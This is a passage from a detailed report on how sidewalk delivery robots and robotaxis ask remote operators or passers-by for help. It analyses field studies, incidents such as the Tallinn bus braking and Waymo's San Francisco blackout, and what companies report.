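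The robot avoided 17 of the 19 obstacles it met. It brushed a trash bin and a narrow pole, but neither contact needed a takeover. The longest stretch without a takeover was 320 meters, and the average for each route ranged from 31 to 198 meters. At those rates, a one-kilometer trip would need between five and 32 takeovers, which is closer to the rate for Kiwi's robots in 2019 than to any rate companies report now.

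Driveways were one of the main reasons for takeovers. The training data had not included them, and the robot often mistook the slope for the sidewalk and followed it toward the building. GPS errors, bright patches and shadows also led the robot off the sidewalk, and it misclassified grassy sidewalks as ground it could not walk on. In most of these cases the robot did not detect its error, so a system that relied on the robot to request help would have missed them.

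Sorokin and colleagues found a possible warning sign in the robot's software. During training in simulation, the system learned to estimate how much reward it could still expect from its current situation, which is roughly a measure of how well things are going. During the Atlanta walks, this value fell when the robot left the sidewalk, met a pedestrian or faced into the sun, and recovered when the situation improved. A company could set a threshold and call an operator whenever the value stayed below it. The researchers did not test this, and they showed only a few examples of the value changing. An alert system would also have to ignore the ordinary dips caused by passing pedestrians.

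### People in the way

Cheon and Shin, who saw workers trailing delivery robots in Seoul, also describe in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2025) how the robots respond to people in their way. They spent a working week at each of two sites, one in a packed commercial district and the other in a newer area of offices and apartments. The robots honked or played a polite recorded request to pass when a person blocked their path, but not when the obstacle was a banner, a delivery box, a dog or another robot.

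The robots' software therefore distinguished people from objects and relied on pedestrians for help first. This makes sense because a person, unlike a box, can step aside. So an object is more likely to require an operator, although Cheon and Shin could not see whether an operator responded.

Pedestrians nearly always gave way, and the robots rarely moved to avoid them. The robots often stopped and honked at lunchtime but drove smoothly in quieter hours. If they had called an operator at each stop, the calls would have come mostly in the same hour as the orders. Asking pedestrians to move shifts that work from the company's staff to people on their way to lunch. The paper is mainly about the method of walking with robots and presents its findings as partial, so it gives no count of the stops.

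In Pittsburgh, the robots waited when people blocked them. Weinberg and colleagues watched a mother and four children surround a robot for over a minute. On another day, two boys pushed one about two feet, then blocked a second with their hands until a Kiwibot employee came over. Waiting works when people are merely curious, but the robots had no way to signal what they needed people to do. In San José, Mineta Transportation Institute observers noticed that pedestrians were unsure where a robot would go next, because it didn't use the eye contact and body language people rely on to negotiate space.

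Pittsburgh's 17 incidents include 13 attacks on robots: seven kicks, three cases of people flipping a robot or throwing it into a dumpster, and three of vandalism. That is a little under one percent of about 1,400 deliveries, close to Kashani's estimate for Serve. Neither figure includes unreported attacks.

More evidence should come from Stockholm, where Starship started running Sweden's first fleet without accompanying staff in 2025. Pelikan, Rudmark and colleagues are filming the robots for two years (*Autonomous Delivery Robots in Dense Urban Environments*, 2026). They have seen Christmas tree sales affect the robots' routes, and project members have asked who is liable when an illegally placed shop sign or pile of building material blocks a robot or causes a collision. Starship is a partner in the project, which gives the researchers access but may make some failures harder to discuss.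 Their early paper does not report how often the robots needed help.

### Getting strangers to help

Anna Dobrosovestnova and colleagues watched Starship's robots in Tallinn, Estonia, for four days in heavy snow. The robots often got stuck, and passers-by cleared the snow in front of them or gave them a gentle push. People seem to help fairly readily, without the company asking and often with some pleasure.

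Starship tested how to encourage passersby to help stranded robots. According to *Who Comes to the Rescue of Stranded Robots?*, a news article reposted by Warehouse Automation that appears to date from about 2019, company researchers placed robots in public as if they were stuck, then hid in nearby restaurants and office buildings to see who would help. People helped more often when a robot made an audible signal, but the article gives no figures for the size of the effect.

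Starship nevertheless chose a voice that greeted customers and did not call for help. The article doesn't explain why. A robot that calls out whenever it is stuck draws attention to its failures and annoys people who live near curbs where robots often get stuck. Starship was also trying to win over pedestrians and local officials at the time, and a quiet robot may have seemed safer.

Another experiment, which Weinberg and colleagues summarize, is consistent with Starship's trials. Researchers secretly controlled a stuck robot and found that passers-by were more likely to help if it asked aloud and kept moving to show it was trying to get free. Some people felt more sympathy for a robot that only beeped.

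Yu, Hoggenmüller and Tomitsch (2024), in *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots*, compared ways for a robot to ask bystanders for help. They identified three common situations from 177 TikTok videos: people are blocking the robot, it needs somebody to press the button at a traffic light, or it is stuck and needs a push. In virtual reality, a robot then asked 24 participants for help in words, by showing emotion or through a small game projected on the ground. For the stuck robot, the game showed cartoon ghosts ahead of it, which participants could chase by pushing the robot forward.

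The games made people more willing to help, especially when the task took more physical effort. Participants found the spoken request less polite and more uncomfortable. The emotional display aroused empathy but lowered their trust in the robot's competence. These findings don't contradict Starship's trials, which compared sound with silence, because Yu and colleagues compared three ways of asking. However, helping is easier in virtual reality than on a street, since participants aren't late for work and the robot weighs nothing. A game that people enjoy once might also irritate them by the tenth encounter.

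### Telling a stopped robot to move

A stalled robot may be a barrier for a wheelchair user. Han, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots*, interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities and eight roboticists, then held four workshops that paired people from the two groups. Several participants with disabilities wanted to be able to order a robot off the sidewalk by voice or with a button. One said that for any sidewalk robot there must be "a way for it to get off the sidewalk".

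Ten of the 15 worried about having to move out of a robot's way themselves. Some would have to drop off the curb without knowing whether they could get back up, and one said that a wheelchair can sink into wet grass. Three pointed out that a robot that stops to yield may stop where their wheelchair needs to go. Turning a manual wheelchair takes effort and precise control, so a robot's standard response to uncertainty, which is to stop, causes a problem for these people. A wheelchair user who co-wrote an earlier study, which Han and colleagues cite, had a similar experience at a Pittsburgh curb ramp.

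Participants also wanted to contact the operator directly. This would be a new kind of trigger, because a blocked pedestrian could call for help even if the robot had not detected a problem. A phone number on the lid, such as Serve's, is a slower way to do this. Participants recognized that an operator might not be available, and thought the robot should then tell people nearby how to disable it temporarily and move it aside.

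Anyone could use such a button, including people who want to annoy the robot or steal its cargo. A reasonable design would make the robot move only a short distance, to a spot its sensors show is clear, and alert an operator at the same time. If there is no room beside the sidewalk, it could back up to the last driveway. A robot with no power or a jammed wheel couldn't do either, so people would still need the instructions for moving it by hand.

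The interviews took place by video call, with pictures and videos of robots as prompts, so the answers reflect what people expect and fear. On the street, Weinberg and colleagues interviewed one wheelchair user who had encountered a Kiwibot in a crosswalk and rated it five out of five for safety because it stopped whenever something was in its way. They seldom saw people with mobility aids near the robots, and one favorable interview isn't enough to show whether the fears are justified.

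One roboticist said that accessibility tends to become a priority for companies "only after a problem occurs". Another, a safety engineer, doubted that human intervention would help much in an extreme case such as a robot running into a toddler, because the harm would be done before anyone could respond.

### Triggers on the street and in company statements

The problems that observers recorded overlap only partly with the ones for which companies say they call in a person.

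| Seen outdoors | Where | Nearest company statement |
|---|---|---|
| Cracked, missing or uneven paving | Pittsburgh, Seoul | Serve and Starship try to keep robots off unsuitable ground |
| Object across the sidewalk | Pittsburgh, Stockholm | Serve names blockages and construction zones |
| Wide road, short walk signal | Detroit | Serve and Kiwibot name crossings, but not signal length |
| Driveway mistaken for the sidewalk | Atlanta | Starship named unfamiliar driveways in 2017 |
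| Caught wheel or tipped robot | Pittsburgh, San José, Tallinn | Serve gives falls as a cause of failed deliveries |
| Person standing in the way | Seoul, Pittsburgh | Starship alerts an assistant after any stop |
| Robots blocking one another | George Mason University, Virginia | Starship alerts an assistant after any stop |

The last row comes from a student who, Warehouse Automation reports, came across four Starship robots in a standoff. Whenever one of them set off, it braked again at once. Every robot was yielding correctly, so none would have had reason to flag its own plan as faulty. A person can end such a deadlock by telling one robot to go first, and so could software that coordinates the fleet.

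Crossings get much less attention in the field studies than in company statements, partly because people on the street can't see an operator approve a crossing but can see a robot with its wheel caught in a grate. Observers on foot are also more likely to notice a robot that stays in one place for ten minutes than one that hesitates for five seconds. The field studies therefore can't show that crossings need less help than companies suggest.

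The difference in the kind of help is harder to explain away. Companies mostly describe remote operators making judgments that the robot can't, such as whether a road is clear or a detour is acceptable. The robots in Pittsburgh mostly needed physical help. A remote operator couldn't have lifted the hose or the caught wheel, but one who saw them could have sent someone.

### Unpaid help

A company can get this physical help by sending a worker or relying on passers-by. A passer-by can free the robot in seconds, while a worker may be half an hour away, and everyone else on the sidewalk benefits when the robot moves. Helpers often enjoy it, like the woman who lifted the robot from the verge, patted it and walked off smiling.

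Dobrosovestnova and colleagues found social media comments in Estonia complaining that the public was doing a company's work for nothing and that stuck robots were obstructing the sidewalk. Yu and colleagues summarize two views of such help, which match the title of the paper *Helping-as-Work and Helping-as-Care*. It can be seen as invisible labor that supports a commercial service or as an emotional response to something that seems to be struggling. The same push can be both, and a company that designs a robot to look sad is using people's care to get free labor. Weinberg and colleagues ask whether a robot that acts endangered to win help is manipulating passersby.

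The size of the request should matter more than its label. Pressing a crossing button for a robot takes a second, and the person may be waiting to cross anyway. Lifting a robot out of mud is harder. It took two people at George Mason, and the student who found the four deadlocked robots there did not think she was strong enough to move even one. A helper could also be hurt or push the robot into the road. It seems fair for a company to ask passersby to press a button, but unwise to depend on them to lift its robots.

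Staffing is the more serious concern. Rescuing a robot once takes a passer-by little effort, but a company that comes to expect rescues can hire fewer workers to fetch its robots. Robots that break down on empty streets or late at night, or that are too heavy to lift, then stay stuck longer, which most affects people who can't step around them.

A company could avoid this by sending a worker as soon as a robot reports that it is stuck and calling the worker off if somebody frees the robot first. A city could require this by limiting how long a robot may block a sidewalk. Pittsburgh had a one-hour limit for moving badly parked electric scooters, and members of its disability task force told officials at public meetings that an hour was too long.

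## What accidents and public complaints show

In most of the accidents and complaints with a usable public record, an earlier call for help would probably not have prevented the harm. Either the robot's software had detected nothing wrong, so it didn't call for help, or a remote operator was already in control. In a few other cases, the robot had stopped in a place where stopping was dangerous, although stopping is normally the safe thing to do.

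| Case | Who was in control | When a person got involved | Missing, late or wrong trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starship, red light, Tallinn, 2026 | Apparently the software | After the collision | No doubt registered about the signal |
| Serve, bus shelter, Chicago, 2026 | Apparently the software | After the crash | Sensors missed the glass |
| Serve, mobility scooter, Los Angeles area, 2025 | Apparently the software | Not known | No check on whether yielding was working |
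| Starship, pedestrian, Arizona State University | Not known | Not known | First contact didn't keep the robot still |
| Coco, cluster, Chicago, 2026 | Apparently the software | Within minutes | No check for crowding |
| Starship, hit by a car, Kentucky, 2021 | Not known | Not known | Possibly none |
| Starship, curb ramp, Pittsburgh, 2019 | Not known | Not known | Wrong waiting point on the map |
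| Coco, railroad tracks, Miami, 2026 | Not known | Before the train came | No known warning to the railroad |
| Serve, police tape, Los Angeles, 2022 | Remote operator | Before the tape | None missing; poor judgment |
| Serve, hit by a Waymo car, Los Angeles area, 2024 | Remote operator | Before the collision | None missing |
| Coco, bus shelter, Chicago, 2026 | Remote operator chose the path | Before the crash | None missing; poor judgment |

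Several entries read "not known" because companies explain what went wrong with a robot more readily than they explain who was controlling it.

### The software detected nothing wrong

At about 6 p.m. on October 26, 2026, a Starship robot entered a crosswalk in Tallinn, Estonia, against a red light. A bus driver braked sharply to avoid it, and standing passengers fell. The city's transport company said up to nine people were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026).

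Starship's chief operating officer, Pepe Aaviksoo, blamed the dim light, an illuminated advertisement behind the traffic lights and the way the signals lined up from the robot's position. Aaviksoo also said the robot's light sensor had not worked properly, according to IT之家's *送货无人车闯红灯致9人受伤，Starship公司甩锅广告牌、否认肇事逃逸* (2026), a Chinese news report. Starship's rule is that a robot does not cross when its software is uncertain, but the software may mistake another lamp for the walk signal with high confidence, in which case the rule would not stop the robot.

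This explanation accounts for the misread light but not for the robot's failure to wait for the bus. Starship says its robots wait when they detect a vehicle nearby, and a city bus should be easy to detect. Perhaps the software gives approaching vehicles less weight when it classifies the light as green, since drivers facing a red light normally stop. If so, the misread light caused both checks to fail. A person approving the crossing might have caught the error, though Starship's assistants see only a blurred, low-resolution feed. A data link to the traffic signal, which the company already has in some areas, would be a more reliable fix.

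The transport company also complained that the robot had left the scene. Aaviksoo denied this and, according to IT之家, said the robot stayed for about ten minutes before it contacted the support team and moved off the road. In The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, the robot first moved to a safe spot beside the road and then stayed there for several minutes. If IT之家's order is right, the robot was in the road for about ten minutes before anybody stepped in, which would be a very late response to a collision. The Machine Record's order fits better with Starship's statement that an assistant is notified whenever a robot stops. Starship has since routed its robots away from the junction and announced software changes.

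The robot's low weight and speed were little comfort here, because the passengers fell when a much heavier vehicle braked.

After a Serve robot hit the Chicago bus shelter, Kashani said the company uses a "Swiss cheese" approach, in which one sensor usually catches what another misses, according to a news story that GRASP Lab reposted. If three sensors each miss one obstacle in a hundred, all three would miss the same one once in a million times, but only if their errors are unrelated. Clean glass can cause several sensors to miss it at once because light passes through it. Vijay Kumar, dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, added that winter dirt makes shelter glass easier to detect and that rain can wash it clear again.

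Sound does not pass through glass, and one of Kumar's students is developing an ultrasonic sensor to detect it. Serve's robots already have ultrasonic sensors, so it would be useful to know which three sensors failed. The company now slows its robots near bus shelters, which compensates for the sensors' weakness only where the glass has been mapped.

On September 12, 2025, Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy, was riding a mobility scooter in West Hollywood when a Serve delivery robot repeatedly swerved into his path and braked. He filmed the robot doing this, and his scooter ran into it. According to Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025), Serve said that a system designed to predict pedestrians' intentions and yield to them had instead made the robot impede Chaney. The company said the robot then stopped because it sensed a person close by, entering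 what Serve calls its "fail-safe state".

Each time the robot moved to where it predicted Chaney would not go, it gave Chaney a reason to change course, which made the prediction wrong. Two people who meet on a sidewalk sometimes get stuck in the same way, each stepping aside in the same direction. The robot would probably have been easier to pass if it had slowed early and held a straight line. Stopping is safest at a distance, because a sudden stop just in front of a moving scooter creates an obstacle.

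Chaney said that the robot also backed into the scooter at the end of the encounter, according to FOX Business' *Man with cerebral palsy films delivery robot colliding with mobility scooter*. Serve told People magazine that the robot had stopped abruptly and had not reversed, Suggest reported. The published statements don't specify whether an operator was connected. Serve's explanation implies that the software was driving, and the encounter was probably too short for an operator to have helped.

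A Starship robot at Arizona State University backed into a pedestrian and knocked them over, according to the AI Incident Database. The pedestrian had waited for the robot to pass and then walked on, when it suddenly reversed. After hitting them, it drove a short distance away, then reversed again and hit them while they were on the ground. The pedestrian reported lower back pain and had a four-inch cut on one arm. A company spokesperson told 404 Media that the robot made contact "at extremely low speed after detecting an oncoming vehicle".

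Starship describes backing up to the curb as normal behavior for a robot that detects a car after starting to cross. This time a person was in the way, and the software either failed to detect them or gave more weight to the car. The second hit is harder to excuse, because a robot that has just hit somebody should stay still until a person has looked at the video, unless it is in a traffic lane. Starship has not described a trigger that would make its robots do this.

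Nobody was hurt when Coco robots clustered together in Chicago on August 31, 2026. In its full statement, in ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026), Coco said its team "identified and corrected the issue quickly" and had the robots back to normal within minutes. Coco also said it had fixed the routing behavior and added safeguards, but did not describe them. One obvious safeguard would be for the central software to count the robots it is sending down the same stretch of sidewalk. This would need no sensors, and the software could hold robots back before they formed a crowd.

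A robot may sometimes be hit when it had no reason to ask for help. In 2021, a Ford Escape clipped a Starship robot that was crossing a street at the University of Kentucky. Lawler, in *The time a human-driven car ran over an autonomous robot*, judged from a TikTok video that the robot seemed to have the right of way. The robot got back to the sidewalk with one or two broken wheels. Starship did not respond to Lawler's questions, so it is unclear whether a person was involved in the crossing. A rule for when to call an operator cannot make a driver yield, but leaving the road after the collision was sensible, whether the robot or an operator decided to do it.

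### Stopping in the wrong place

On October 21, 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing a four-lane street at the University of Pittsburgh. A Starship robot was stopped on the curb ramp on the far side. Ackerman wrote in CityLab (2019) that it had not crossed with the other pedestrians and did not move as the walk signal was ending. The traffic light turned green while Ackerman was still in the street, so Ackerman climbed the curb beside the ramp, which is painful and can leave a wheelchair stuck halfway up.

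Starship's spokesman, Henry Harris-Burland, apologized the next day. He said that robots were meant to wait behind the ramp and blamed a mapping error at that intersection, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019). By that night the company had reviewed the robot's video and sent a new statement without an apology, in which it said that Ackerman had traveled "past the robot without stopping" (The Pitt News, 2019).

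The video doesn't necessarily contradict Ackerman, because somebody who mounts a curb to avoid a robot may well pass it without stopping. Pittsburgh City Paper reported that Ackerman defended the word "trapped", saying it referred to having to change path. According to CBS News' *Food Delivery Robot Resumes Testing On Pitt Campus*, Starship resumed testing after changing its maps so that the robots' routes left more space at crosswalks, and people supervised the robots on the street and remotely.

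Starship did not mention a remote assistant in its statements. Its robots had only recently begun travelling around campus without a handler walking behind them, and the company may still have used people to approve crossings. If so, the robot could have stayed on the ramp because it was waiting for approval, though this is a guess.

A robot's software is unlikely to report a wait at a curb, since robots are supposed to wait there. Sitting still through a whole walk signal, or a wheelchair heading for the ramp the robot occupied, could have prompted a call. But Ackerman had only seconds, so the robot would have needed to back away by itself. Choosing a waiting point clear of the ramp in advance is simpler and more reliable.

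That still requires room for the robot behind the ramp, and Ackerman doubted there was any. The problem also went beyond one badly mapped corner. Earlier the same day, Heather Tomko, another wheelchair user at the university, had been unable to get past a robot in the middle of a sidewalk. Anat Caspi, who directs a center for accessible technology at the University of Washington, told FreightWaves' *Socializing the autonomous robot* that engineers are "pretty good at avoiding collisions" but not at teaching robots how to behave around people. The robot on the ramp hit nobody, so a safety system that tracked only collisions would have missed the incident.

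Within days of the Chaney collision, somebody filmed a Serve robot blocking a Los Angeles fire truck that had its emergency signals on. It is unclear why the robot was there or whether an operator was trying to move it. A siren would be a good trigger for requesting an operator's help, because it is loud and distinctive and gives several seconds' warning.

A Coco robot broke down on railroad tracks in Miami and was hit by a train. According to the company's statement in FOX Business' *SEE IT* (2026), its robots crossed those tracks several times a day, monitored by human safety pilots. But Guillermo Dapelo, who filmed the collision, said that a nearby Uber Eats driver had contacted Coco with the robot's location and that the train arrived within minutes. If the pilots learned of the breakdown only from the driver, their monitoring had failed for most of the 15 minutes that the robot stood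 there.

An operator in that position can still call the railroad. American crossings generally have a blue sign with an emergency number and a code that identifies the crossing. Coco has not said whether anybody called the number. A company that runs robots over tracks should show that number on the operator's screen and have the operator call the railroad before calling a retrieval crew. The danger was foreseeable, since the AI Incident Database records that a freight train in Oregon had already run over a stranded Starship robot.

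### A person was already in control

In 2022, a remote operator monitored and assisted Serve's robots at every intersection, and took control if a robot could not find its way around an obstacle within 30 seconds, according to TechCrunch's *This robot crossed a line it shouldn’t have* (2022). Serve gave that time limit to a reporter but does not repeat it in its annual reports, and no other sidewalk delivery company appears to have given one.

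The rule brought in an operator at the right moment that September, when a robot reached a corner that police had taped off while responding to a report of a shooting at Hollywood High School. The report turned out to be a hoax. The operator took over and stopped the robot at the tape. Bystanders then lifted the tape and seemed to wave the robot through, and the operator drove on. Serve told Motherboard that its procedure was to take another route and not cross barrier tape, but that the supervisor "believed they were being waved through".

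Kashani told TechCrunch that the robot "did the right thing; it stopped", and concluded that the company should rely more on AI because people make many mistakes. The incident is weak evidence for that conclusion because, by the company's account, the operator had already taken over, so a person both stopped the robot and started it again. The software might have refused to cross, as Kashani said it would, but somebody would still have had to decide where the robot should go.

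The operator had no reliable way to tell whether the people lifting the tape had any authority. Kashani suggested adding software that recognizes police and reminds the operator of the law, and sharing information with police so robots avoid such scenes. Serve already had a flat ban on crossing tape, which costs less and would have been enough here if Serve had gotten its operators to follow it.

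A remote operator was also in control on December 27, 2024, when a Waymo robotaxi hit a Serve robot in West Hollywood. Serve confirmed this to TechCrunch, whose *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024) reported that the company still routinely used remote control at intersections. In its annual reports, Serve writes only vaguely that supervisors "can assist" at crossings, but evidently they routinely did, at least up to the end of 2024.

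According to Waymo's crash report to the federal road safety agency, NHTSA (2025), the robot was in the crosswalk while the signal showed a steady red hand. It stopped in the street, the Waymo car began a right turn, and the robot moved again into the car's path. The car hit it at four miles per hour. In the video TechCrunch describes, the robot had reached the far curb and backed up to align with the ramp just before the collision.

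These accounts are consistent if the robot started on the walk signal and ran out of time while trying to find the ramp. Or it may have started on red, as the person who posted the video claimed. Waymo had an interest in showing that the robot was at fault, and its report lists damage to both machines, while TechCrunch reported none.

Either way, the robot's stop and restart probably made the collision more likely. A turning driver, human or automated, may assume that a stopped robot is yielding. An operator lining up a robot with a ramp at night will probably be watching the curb and notice an approaching car a moment late. Serve's robots can override an operator's command that would cause a collision, but it is unclear whether that system was active or classified the car as a threat.

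In the Coco bus shelter crash, the robot's sensors were having trouble detecting the glass, and the operator was looking through the robot's cameras. The flat morning light that hid the glass from the sensors may therefore have hidden it from the operator too. An operator who works from the robot's own video brings better judgment but has no independent view. Hansen said that the crash "was not a sensor malfunction", according to the news story that GRASP Lab reposted. Coco's new ban on going through bus shelters is a good rule because the operator doesn't have to judge whether there is glass.

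Serve's shelter crash happened two days before Coco's, at a different shelter in the same city. Even in that short time, a city that required prompt reports and shared them could have warned every company about the glass before Coco's operator chose a path through it.

### Why viral videos cannot give a rate

The public sees an accident on video only if someone films it and posts a video that other people want to share, so a robot that blocks a curb ramp for a minute at night leaves no such record. The Chaney video had more than 26 million views in under two weeks, perhaps because it showed a man shouting at a robot that kept getting in the way.

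Some injuries take a long time to become public. 404 Media used police records to report the Arizona State case in *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize*. In a statement quoted by Futurism, Starship referred to a situation "over a year ago". The pedestrian needed treatment, but the case had not gone viral, unlike the Chaney collision, which caused no reported injury.

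Collections of such cases also contain mistakes. *More Problems at Serve Robotics (SERV)* (Dorsey, 2026), an investor newsletter critical of Serve, lists the Miami train collision among that company's failures, although the robot was Coco's. It also includes a video of a Serve robot stuck in a little snow until a resident pushed it out, but the video doesn't show how often this happens.

Calculating a rate also requires a count of trips, miles or crossings to divide by, which only the companies have. They can choose how to categorize incidents too. Hansen said that Coco's robots had covered more than a million miles and that the shelter crash was the first incident "of this kind", which may mean only crashes into bus shelters. Even if the claim is accurate, one event in a million miles is weak evidence of how often such crashes happen. If they happen at random, that record is compatible with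 a true rate anywhere from about one in 40 million miles to nearly six in every million.

In a large fleet, even rare errors happen regularly. Starship's robots make 125,000 road crossings a day, so an error that affects one crossing in a million would occur about every eight days. Most of those errors would go unnoticed because no vehicle would be coming. The Tallinn collision is therefore not enough to estimate how often Starship's robots misread a red light, and a lack of other videos would not show that the problem is rare.

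Videos are still useful for finding out what can go wrong. One clear case is enough to show that a robot can stop on a ramp or that an operator can drive through a police line. Companies have changed their maps, software and rules after single incidents.

### What companies have to report

Chicago relies heavily on complaints. In 2022 its council approved a pilot program for delivery robots, and by spring 2026 Coco and Serve had about 100 robots there between them. In December 2025 the city added a category for the robots to 311, its system for residents' requests and complaints. Residents can use it to report a blocked ramp without a video, and the city can compare complaints across neighborhoods or months. But a resident can't tell who was controlling the robot or whether it had called for help, and the number of complaints depends on how many people know about the category. Whether the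 companies must report collisions to the city is unclear from public accounts of the pilot.

Chicago has some leverage over the companies. The pilot will end in May 2027 unless the council acts, and local aldermen can influence where the robots go. Daniel La Spata, who represents the 1st Ward, refused to let the companies expand there after a survey in which more than 83 percent of almost 500 respondents strongly opposed expansion. People who dislike the robots were probably more likely to answer, so the survey is better evidence of strong local opposition than of average opinion. The city could require proper incident reports as a condition of any extension of the pilot.

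Federal reporting rules seem to cover the other party in a collision better than the robot. The best official record of the West Hollywood crash exists because a federal order on automated vehicles required Waymo to file a report on its car. Serve does not appear to have had a similar duty. Patronis (2026), a member of Congress, asked the National Transportation Safety Board whether the Miami collision had triggered its reporting requirements for railroad accidents. Those requirements apply to the railroad and mostly concern deaths, serious injuries and costly damage, so a train crushing a small robot may well not trigger them.

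Tallinn's transport company said that leaving an accident without meeting a participant's legal obligations may be an offense, and that police would have to establish what happened. The rule is awkward for a robot, which should get out of the road quickly but can't meaningfully wait for the police. A company could meet both needs by having an operator move the robot to the nearest safe spot, call the police and keep the robot there until they arrive.

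Companies also hold most of the evidence. In Frisco, Texas, in 2020, a Starship robot hit a car waiting at a light, and the driver could not get a copy of the company's video, according to Lawler. Starship paid for the repairs, which cost more than $2,600, after a television station contacted it. On university campuses, Starship asked police to make it the first point of contact so that it could "lead" investigations, Futurism reported. A company has the logs and can often explain a failure fastest, but it should not decide alone which failures count as incidents.

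A useful report could be short, stating whether software or a person was controlling the robot, whether the robot had called for help and when somebody answered, and how long it stayed in the way. Companies that log interventions should already have this information, which would fill in most of the "not known" entries in the table. If a city also required companies to report the number of trips and crossings, the city could calculate an incident rate.

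The Arizona State injury became public through university police records, and student reporters followed the Pittsburgh dispute from Ackerman's first complaint to the changed statement. This source of public evidence is already shrinking because Starship recently decided to stop serving universities. WPI, one of the campuses it served, announced the decision in *An Update on Starship Food Delivery Robots*.

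## How sidewalk robots and robotaxis differ in when they ask for help

Robotaxis mostly ask for help when their software can't tell what a scene means, such as which lane a row of traffic cones closes. A remote helper usually supplies a fact or suggests a path, and the car keeps driving itself. Sidewalk robot companies use remote helpers this way too, but some also let them steer. Remote steering is easier to justify for a light, slow robot, at least on a wide sidewalk. It is much harder to justify in a road or on a curb ramp, because the main dangers there are other people's vehicles and the robot blocking the way.

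### What prompts a robotaxi to ask

The robotaxi company Waymo has explained its requests for help in the most detail. *Fleet response* (2024) compares them to phoning a friend. A car that meets an odd arrangement of cones might ask a remote agent which lane the cones close. The agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D model of what the car detects, and can rewind the video to see how the situation arose. In harder cases, the agent can tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path for it to consider.

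Some requests are for permission. Waymo's cars don't normally drive onto private driveways, but on a blocked, narrow street a remote agent can suggest using one to let a truck through. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, has remote staff approve choices that take a vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". A sidewalk robot that needs to use a driveway to get around a parked van is in much the same position.

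May Mobility's description comes from letters to the US Senate. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven developers of self-driving vehicles how they use remote staff. Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks, gave an unusual road closure as its example. Motional said its cars stop and send an agent a proposed plan, which the agent approves or replaces. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, said its staff might assess a scene or suggest a path.

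A Waymo car often isn't stuck when it asks for help. Waymo's letter says its cars may ask for context "even if the ADS [automated driving system] can confidently proceed". The car keeps making its own decisions while it waits, and Waymo says the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent answers.

In Serve's published example, the robot asks for help after finding that it can't continue along its path. A robotaxi should ask earlier, while it is still moving, because stopping in a traffic lane holds up everybody behind it. A sidewalk robot can usually stop before asking.

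These lists of triggers also go out of date quickly. Motional wrote that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 but about 6 percent in early 2026, after its cars got better at changing lanes to avoid them. These percentages don't show how far the total number of interactions fell.

### How many people answer

Waymo treats its ratio of agents to cars as confidential, but figures in its letter suggest roughly 43 cars per agent. In early 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any moment, for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. Half of the agents work in the Philippines. A more experienced team in the United States handles collisions, police and towing.

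Not all of those cars are on the road at once, so trips are a better basis. At 400,000 paid trips a week, each agent on duty covered about 34 trips an hour. An agent who answered a request every 30 seconds without a break could handle about three and a half requests per trip. The real average must be lower, because requests would back up if agents had no spare time.

Waymo's fleet and ridership have since grown. According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Waymo had 4,488 driverless cars in November 2026 and now provides more than half a million rides a week.

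None of the seven companies would tell the senator how often its vehicles ask for help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. May Mobility argued that such figures "aren't comparable and could be misleading" because companies define them differently. The sidewalk industry's figures have the same problem, but companies could solve much of it by publishing their definitions.

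Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise, said in 2023 that its cars received remote help 2 to 4 percent of the time. The company confirmed that they called for it every four to five miles. Cruise has since closed, so both figures are only of historical interest.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

The clearest public example of a robotaxi trigger going wrong comes from December 20, 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's (2026) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but may first ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go. They wait for the answer, which normally comes promptly.

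At about 5 p.m., requests for help from Waymo's robotaxis rose far above their usual level, and the answers slowed down. Some cars stood still at dark intersections, and Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped in the middle of an intersection, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, about two per car. In over 96 percent of these, the car drove on by itself. Workers had to retrieve the car in the rest, at most about 64. The count includes stops in ordinary congestion, so it overstates the delay caused by waiting for agents. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been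 fewer than one for every four crossings.

An example with invented rates shows how such a rule can fail suddenly. Suppose each of the 829 cars reached a dark signal every two minutes and asked for help at about one in three. Together they would send about 138 requests a minute. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 agents could answer 140 a minute, provided they handled no requests from other cities. If requests rose slightly above that, the queue would grow until the signals came back on.

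Waymo wrote that it had introduced the confirmation rule out of caution when its service was small. The rule had worked in smaller outages. The company now gets an alert when requests about dark signals jump, and it can mark an area as blacked out so that its cars there ask less often. Zoox wrote in its letter to the Senate that it can offer fewer robotaxis when its remote staff are too busy, which reduces the number of requests.

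Sidewalk robots that needed approval at every crossing could overload their operators in the same way, but nobody would have to swerve around a robot waiting at the curb.

Some of the stopped robotaxis also blocked one another. Clearing such a jam may mean moving certain cars first, which is hard if remote staff deal with each car separately, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a center for internet law. Sidewalk robots have the same weakness on a smaller scale, as the Coco cluster in Chicago and the four deadlocked Starship robots in Virginia showed.

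### Wrong answers and missing questions

On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote agent in Michigan whether the bus's signals were active. The agent answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports that six vehicles passed the bus in all and that there was no crash.

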